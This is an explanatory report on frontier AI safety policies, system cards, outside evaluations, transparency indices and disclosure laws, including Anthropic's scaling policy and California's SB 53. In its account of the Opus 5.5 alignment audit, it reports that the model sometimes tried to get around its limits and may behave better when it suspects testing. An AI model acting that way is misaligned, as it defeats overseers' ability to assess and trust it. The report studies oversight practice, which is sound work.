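Tests are better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools or further training, as OpenAI acknowledged about ARC's experiments on GPT-4. The policies therefore allow for this uncertainty. Anthropic's 2025 rules required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give staff time to prepare.

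On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to adopt policies of this kind. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

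The signatories also promised to report publicly on how they carried out these commitments and to explain outsiders' role in assessing risk. They could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The promise did not mention system cards or set a deadline for reporting on each model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

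### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it had not required for any earlier model. Earlier Claude models were released under ASL-2, in which Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 called for defences against sophisticated attackers other than states.

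The ASL-3 threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In one trial, participants planned how they would acquire a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic considered this too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, so it applied ASL-3 under its own rule without having shown that Opus 4 needed it.

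Anthropic could have kept testing until it had a firmer answer, but that would have delayed the launch. It had also prepared the safeguards in advance. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model had not required ASL-3 but that it expected models in the near future to. On the same day, Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

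The safeguards on use mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Classifiers screened conversations in real time and blocked dangerous ones. More powerful classifiers, too slow to run during a conversation, searched for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic exempted some users from the blocking. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company also limited outgoing network traffic to protect the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would force a thief to copy them slowly, giving staff more time to notice.

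The main harm from an unnecessary classifier is that it blocks some biologists' questions, while a missing one could contribute to a mass killing, so the precaution was easy to defend. The public learned that Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4, but the original question of what the model could do remained open.

### The rewrite of February 2026

When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's policy still contained a promise from 2023, which the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, in which it no longer commits to doing this regardless of what competitors do.

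Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, one threshold covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish the results, but it does not guarantee that this will be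 enough.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would wait until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it would wait until its own safety measures were at least as good. Both conditions require knowing a good deal about other companies' secret work, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

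### Risk Reports

The new policy also introduced Risk Reports. A system card comes out with a model, whereas a Risk Report appears every three to six months and covers all of Anthropic's public models, along with internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic uses each report to describe how each catastrophe might happen, what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly discuss how that model changes the analysis, usually in the model's system card.

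Specialists draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. Both must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose the same danger.

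A Risk Report can also reveal safeguards that failed after launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025, when Opus 4 launched, until April 2026. The gap lasted eleven months, though contractors are a narrower group than the public. On launch day, Anthropic could only describe how it intended the classifiers to work.

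### Inside the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is typical of this period. Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 throughout with Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version of Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards.

The card opens with the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones, which could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards already used on Fable 5.1.

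Anthropic found Opus 5.5 as good as Mythos 5.1 at AI research, or slightly better, but far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. Its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Measuring AI's contribution involves a lot of interpretation, because research can also speed up when a company hires people or buys more computing power.

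The card also covers cyber capability, although version 3.0 of the policy has no threshold for it. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack, but temporarily set its classifiers to block more than it thought necessary. The classifiers send most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

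The agent tests show how important those classifiers are. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and using a computer, without the extra safeguards that customers encounter. Of all the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

Anthropic also reports how its models handle ordinary misuse. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. No threshold applies to these results, so the policy does not prescribe a response to them.

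The main part of the alignment assessment is an automated audit of about 2,000 simulated scenarios, in which Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that the attempts found were minor and that the model reported them itself. However, Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being tested, according to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026). If it behaves better when it suspects this, the audit overstates the improvement. Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low and refers readers to its August Risk Report for the argument.

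Two outside organisations, Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR, which grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest in which programmers train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as they can. Anthropic describes the outside findings as consistent with its own.

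METR's role was limited. METR (2026) says it worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold or assess the model's alignment. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). In return, it got deeper access, including the model's unedited chain of thought and a version without the usual guardrails.

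### From a test result to a release

Across the chemical and biological tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because of weaknesses in its work. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of these weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could not substitute for scarce human experts and was therefore below CB-2, so the safeguards used on Fable 5.1 were enough for its release.

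Only the scores and the observed weaknesses come from tests. Anthropic's staff had to decide how small a difference counts as modest and which weaknesses disqualify a model. An expert team might work around a flaw that spoils a model's test results.

Anthropic also defined CB-2 itself, and it changed the definition during 2026. In version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately funded teams with expert support. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that version 3.3 narrowed this to models that can stand in for world-leading specialists. A model that saved an expert team months of work might have met the first definition but not the second. Mowshowitz objected that a lack of top specialists is only one of many barriers to making a new weapon. He also objected that Anthropic's card for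 Opus 4.8 called the change a clarification.

The consequences of a wrong CB-2 rating would depend on how someone gained access to the model. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's main response to CB-2 was to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, and it had already expanded the biological safeguards on Opus 5.5. Theft is the greater worry because at CB-2 Anthropic recommends that the industry protect weights against most attacks by leading state hackers, a much higher standard than protection against opportunistic thieves.

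Judging a new model by its predecessor saves work and is reasonable if the earlier judgement was sound. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. That report also covered an unreleased model, so the increase may not apply to Opus 5, but readers of the July card could not have known that Anthropic was about to raise its estimate.

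### Developers as their own examiners

Critics object that the same company sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules. Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published that month, stressed that such policies are voluntary. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision since February.

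The tests have also become less decisive. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out that the model had reached a threshold for automated research, and relied on a survey of its own employees. Employees know best how useful a model is in their research, but they also work for the company that wants to release it. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complained that by July 2026 models were doing so well on the autonomy tests that the results no longer distinguished between them.

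Anthropic defends changing its tests on the grounds that knowledge of the risks changes too. When it stopped fixing its tests in advance in 2024, it argued that predefined tests could miss new dangers or raise alarms too early. GovAI sides with Anthropic on the broken promise, with reservations. It considers honesty about a company's constraints better than commitments the company will not keep, but thinks the effect will depend on how Anthropic and its competitors act. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counters that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Learning later that the promise was unrealistic does little to help an employee who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary.

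Outside review would answer the objection more directly, and the first attempts show that it can produce unwelcome findings. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, with access to some unpublished material. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk in this area from Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, but Anthropic had said that its Risk Reports would give the reasoning behind its decisions.

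Version 3.0 requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for readers to judge its conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review at other times and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not use that power for the August report.

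Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It has also promised to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own policy, but the check covers only procedures, not whether the decisions were right.

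## 2025 to 2026: late, missing and incomplete cards

Outsiders can question a developer's safety reasoning only if the developer publishes it. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI released four prominent products without a system card. Three of those products got a card later.

| Product | Release in 2025 | Card | Delay | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | Only Pro subscribers had access |
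| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None planned | – | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Last updated 20 August | Unclear | None |

### Deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI launched its web research agent on 2 February, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI's second AI agent has been officially released*. At first only ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use it. The agent ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had neither released nor documented. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had published a system card for the smaller o3-mini.

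Mowshowitz asked OpenAI why deep research had no system card and published the answer in *We're in Deep Research*. OpenAI said it had tested the model and rated it "Medium" risk, a level at which its policy allowed release. It said it would publish a card when it opened the product to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. It did both on 25 February (Willison, 2025, *Deep research System Card*).

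OpenAI says in its *Deep research System Card* (2025) that it completed rigorous safety testing before the Pro launch and continued testing in the following weeks. By that account, the product had been tested before Pro subscribers used it, but nobody outside the company could examine the results for 23 days. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI thought it had to publish a card only once free users, Plus subscribers or API customers could use a model. He objected that anyone could pay the $200, although he thought the product was probably mostly harmless. The price and the limit of 100 queries a month would discourage casual misuse but would hardly stop someone planning a serious attack.

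On 25 March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, labelled it "experimental" and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who was in charge of the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the model was experimental. She said Google wanted to collect feedback from a limited release, improve the model and publish a card with the production version, and that Google had already run safety tests. But TIME reported that Google had by then given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

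Google published the card on 16 April, when it began calling the model a "preview". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that the card was six pages long and that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". For example, it lacked results from red teaming. Bankston suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or that it might have decided to hold back the results until the full launch, and Doshi's account fits the second explanation.

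On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that detailed specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It planned to publish a fuller report only "once per model family". Bankston worried that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity would then get no separate results, even though fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

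### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to API customers on 14 April. A day later a spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and would not get its own card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Kahn and Nolan write that OpenAI's reason was that o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models on 16 April, with a safety report.

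OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, its earlier general model. In a comparison it published, paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though below the level at which it would withhold a model. Without a card for GPT-4.1, readers could not tell whether it exceeded that level.

A few safety scores came out when OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, worse than o3 and GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people. The two scores suggest opposite conclusions about how well the model resists jailbreaks, which a system card would normally have explained.

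xAI gave the least explanation for Grok 4's missing card. It released the model on 9 July and did not answer questions about a card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but he asked reasonable questions about which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

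Users soon found that when they asked for the model's opinion on political subjects, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. xAI had not documented this behaviour. The company said it had investigated and changed the instructions it gives the model.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the words "Last updated: August 20, 2025", six weeks after the launch. Yet TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had still not released a safety report, so the date of first publication is uncertain. Customers who used Grok 4 through Microsoft had another source. Microsoft ran its own tests and warned in its catalogue that Grok 4 was less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly. It found a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on jailbreak tests.

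### The British legislators' letter

On 29 August 2025, 60 members of the British Parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI published their open letter. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they wanted Google to:

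- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
- publish safety reports for all future models on a fixed timetable
- name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, and say when they did so

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a model, so the complaint about lateness was weaker than the one about outside testing. In *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI says only that the delay broke the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It calls Google's silence about its testers an explicit violation, because the signatories had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report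 in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not answered reporters who asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

The Seoul exception for risky or commercially sensitive details is hard to apply here. When TIME asked about the letter in August, Google named the AI Security Institute and three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It could probably have named them safely in April too.

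Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the public release. Testing after release can still find problems for Google to fix, but it cannot inform the decision to release the model. A card that gave the dates of outside tests would have made the timing clear.

### When a card is due

The label "experimental" describes a developer's plans for a model, so the public learns little from it about how many people can already use the model. A small trial with known participants could justify publishing a card later, but OpenAI published its DALL-E 2 document in 2022, when only about 400 people had access. In 2025, OpenAI sold a product for three weeks without a card, and Google gave hundreds of millions of people access to a model without one.

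The argument that a model doesn't need a full card because it is not a frontier model has more support in the companies' promises. The 2023 White House commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released. Writing a full card for every minor update would also take staff away from testing the models that matter most.

But a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with its rivals, and OpenAI's own capability thresholds are absolute. If its best model is close to a threshold, its second-best may be too, and may have weaker safeguards. The defence also conflicts with the position Mowshowitz had reported in February, under which OpenAI should have published a card because it released GPT-4.1 to API customers straight away.

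The legislators' definition is easier to apply, because outsiders can see when a model becomes available to the public. It would not require a long document for every release. For a modest update, a developer could state which earlier test results still apply and which tests it has repeated. OpenAI did not give GPT-4.1's buyers this information at launch.

### What the published documents leave out

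A card that arrives on time can still omit a great deal. A Stanford-led team has scored companies on their disclosures since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on a 100-point scale. Its indicators cover how a company builds its main model, the model itself and what happens after release. They include the sources of training data and the hardware and energy used in training. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

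The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher, and some important companies did not prepare one in 2025. The 17-point drop in the average therefore doesn't mean that a typical company withdrew that much information. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the companies in both editions, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral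 37.

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They reported many tests of capability and risk, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. OpenAI had found such an overlap in GPT-4's data.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring. They first examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and documents on five leading models, and counted 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. They then built a program that searches the web for a developer's statements on each subject. Three language models vote on whether the material is detailed, superficial or absent. Safety tests and severe risks make up 45% of the score.

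Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The models from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, and most other providers fell below 60%. The largest gap was in tests for deception, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points, at 4 points per model. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety.

xAI came near the top of this ranking and shared last place in the Stanford one. The two projects measured different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave most weight to safety subjects, on which xAI had written a good deal by the time of Grok 4.1, while the Stanford index also asks in detail about data, labour and computing power. Wan and colleagues had also finished scoring before October 2025, and Grok 4.1 came out in November. Neither score shows whether a model is safe. A developer can describe a poor test in detail, or report an alarming result openly, and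 score well for it.

### Why cards are hard to compare

A test score is hard to interpret unless readers know how the test was run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the results were missing at least one basic setting, such as the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

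Where developers and outside testers had both reported on the same model and test, the outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. The results came from leaderboards, papers, blogs and model cards, and from records that 30 organisations had contributed in a standard format. A setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a long PDF might therefore count as missing, though reporting it that way would still be a problem for a reader comparing ten models.

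For 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second measurement to compare. In about half of the groups with results from several organisations, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of these differences may come from the test conditions, but nobody can tell how much without knowing the settings.

*Evaluation Cards* proposes linking each score to the exact test, section and scoring method behind it. In one example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500. A better model could have a lower reported score if its developer used a different part of the test family.

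Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) met the same difficulties in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* when they tried to reduce leading models' documents to the size of a trading card. Developers run different tests, or run the same benchmark with different tools, subsets of tasks and amounts of reasoning. Many models now score close to the maximum on older benchmarks, so small differences mean little. Harder replacements separate the models again but prevent comparison with earlier models.

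Free Systems' own cards also have these problems. *Model Cards*, the online version of the project, lists a score of 99.9 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out unfamiliar games. That score can be fairly compared with a rival model's only if both models ran with the same tools and settings.

The documents also have different purposes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and tests for dangerous knowledge. In its later card for Grok 4.5, xAI states that the card's main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities and where it is most useful. Looking for a safety trend across the two would mean comparing a risk assessment with something closer to a product description.

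### Secrecy, speed and length

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. The prompts and answers from a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. The White House and Seoul commitments allowed developers to withhold such details. A reporting standard called STREAM is specific to chemical and biological tests. Reuel and colleagues include it among the frameworks that set out what to report but do not monitor whether developers report it.

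Security does not explain most of the gaps. Publishing a temperature setting or the name of an outside tester would not help anyone make a weapon. Commercial secrecy is a more likely reason for leaving out training data and methods, which competitors could copy. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between disclosure and secrecy, and point out that the rules are mostly voluntary, so a company that discloses more than its competitors puts only itself at a disadvantage.

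Developers also release models quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new ones in the first days of September 2026. A thorough card needs contributions from engineers, safety researchers and communications staff, who normally work separately. Even so, OpenAI published a card with o3 and o4-mini in the same week that it declined to write one for GPT-4.1, so it could meet the deadline when it decided that a model needed one. Croft asked TIME how much of Google's investment in AI went into public safety and how much into computing power.

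Some developers' cards are no longer thin. Campsie and colleagues gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues had proposed cards of one or two pages. Few customers or legislators will read a 30,000-word card for every release, and many rely on people such as Mowshowitz, whose reviews can also be as long as a book.

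Shortening the cards would remove evidence that specialists need. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that developers add 20 to 30 standard, machine-readable fields, including exact test names, types of training data and known risks. Readers could then compare models in a table and turn to the full card for the reasoning. The *Evaluation Cards* tool already offers separate views for researchers and policy staff, but it can display only published information.

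Judging by IBM's score, a company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may lose less by being open than the developers of the most capable models. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects companies say least about, and they suggest that governments consider intervening.

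## 2025 to 2026: laws that require a published safety report

Legislators have added deadlines for a model's safety report and penalties for failing to publish one, both of which the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 lacked. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's begin in January 2027. The American laws require developers to publish a report, while the EU rules mostly require them to send one to a regulator in confidence.

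### What the EU's regulator receives

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a provider can meet its duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a provider has complied with the Act.

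Signatories prepare three main documents. The first is a form that documents the model, including its size, training data and energy use. OpenAI left much of this out of its GPT-4 report. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must keep the form up to date and give relevant parts to companies that build the model into their own products. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, can also request the form.

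The second document is a safety framework, similar to the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. It must define levels of risk, describe the safeguards for each level and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. It must also review the framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and record any failures to follow it.

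The third is the Model Report, in which the company tells the AI Office how it assessed a particular model's risks and why it considers them acceptable. The company must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

Companies have to publish much less than they give the AI Office. The AI Act requires a public summary of the training content. Under the Code, companies publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. A company could therefore send the AI Office a thorough report and publish only a short version.

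Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The AI Office must keep what companies send it confidential, so the public may not learn of a dispute unless one side announces it.

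### How much access outside evaluators need

The Code also requires signatories to have independent experts evaluate their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a company may skip this evaluation if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

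Evaluators must get "appropriate" access, which the Code does not define in practical terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
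| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results | More innovative processes |

With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers and sometimes the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as the probability it gives each possible next token. White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, an option ARC did not have with GPT-4.

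Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations exceed 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat them, so they are less likely to miss or exaggerate a dangerous capability.

Giving evaluators deeper access creates risks for the developer. Evaluators could work out a model's size from its token probabilities, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms.

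Current practice is closer to the bottom of this scale than it may seem. Even the deeper access that OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol would count as black-box under the definitions of Charnock and colleagues. How they match their levels to the Code is also only their interpretation, and the AI Office could decide either way on whether AL1 is enough for a major release.

### What California requires

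California enacted *SB 53* on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of:

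- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their own safety framework
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow the framework

A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

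Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Large developers must also publish their safety framework and follow it, so a company can now break the law by ignoring its own framework. It can still change the framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For models it uses internally, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

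The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. Five customers at the ceiling of OpenAI's Grow tier could together spend that much in a month. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the law by publishing nothing faces no fine under it. Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and simplified the disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

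### Claude Opus 5.5 and the California list

Most of the basic items are product facts that take up a few lines. The release date and the four risk summaries are a better test of a card. This is how Anthropic's publications for Claude Opus 5.5 compare with those items, assuming the model is above the computing threshold:

| SB 53 item | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Release date, with a report by the time of deployment | A system card dated 22 September 2026, the day of release |
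| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Tests covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated research and misalignment |
| Results | The model has CB-1 but not CB-2 weapons capabilities, matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test, and poses a low overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Frontier Design and METR tested the model before release |
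| Other steps under the framework | Expanded biological safeguards, and a reference to the August Risk Report for the full argument on misalignment |

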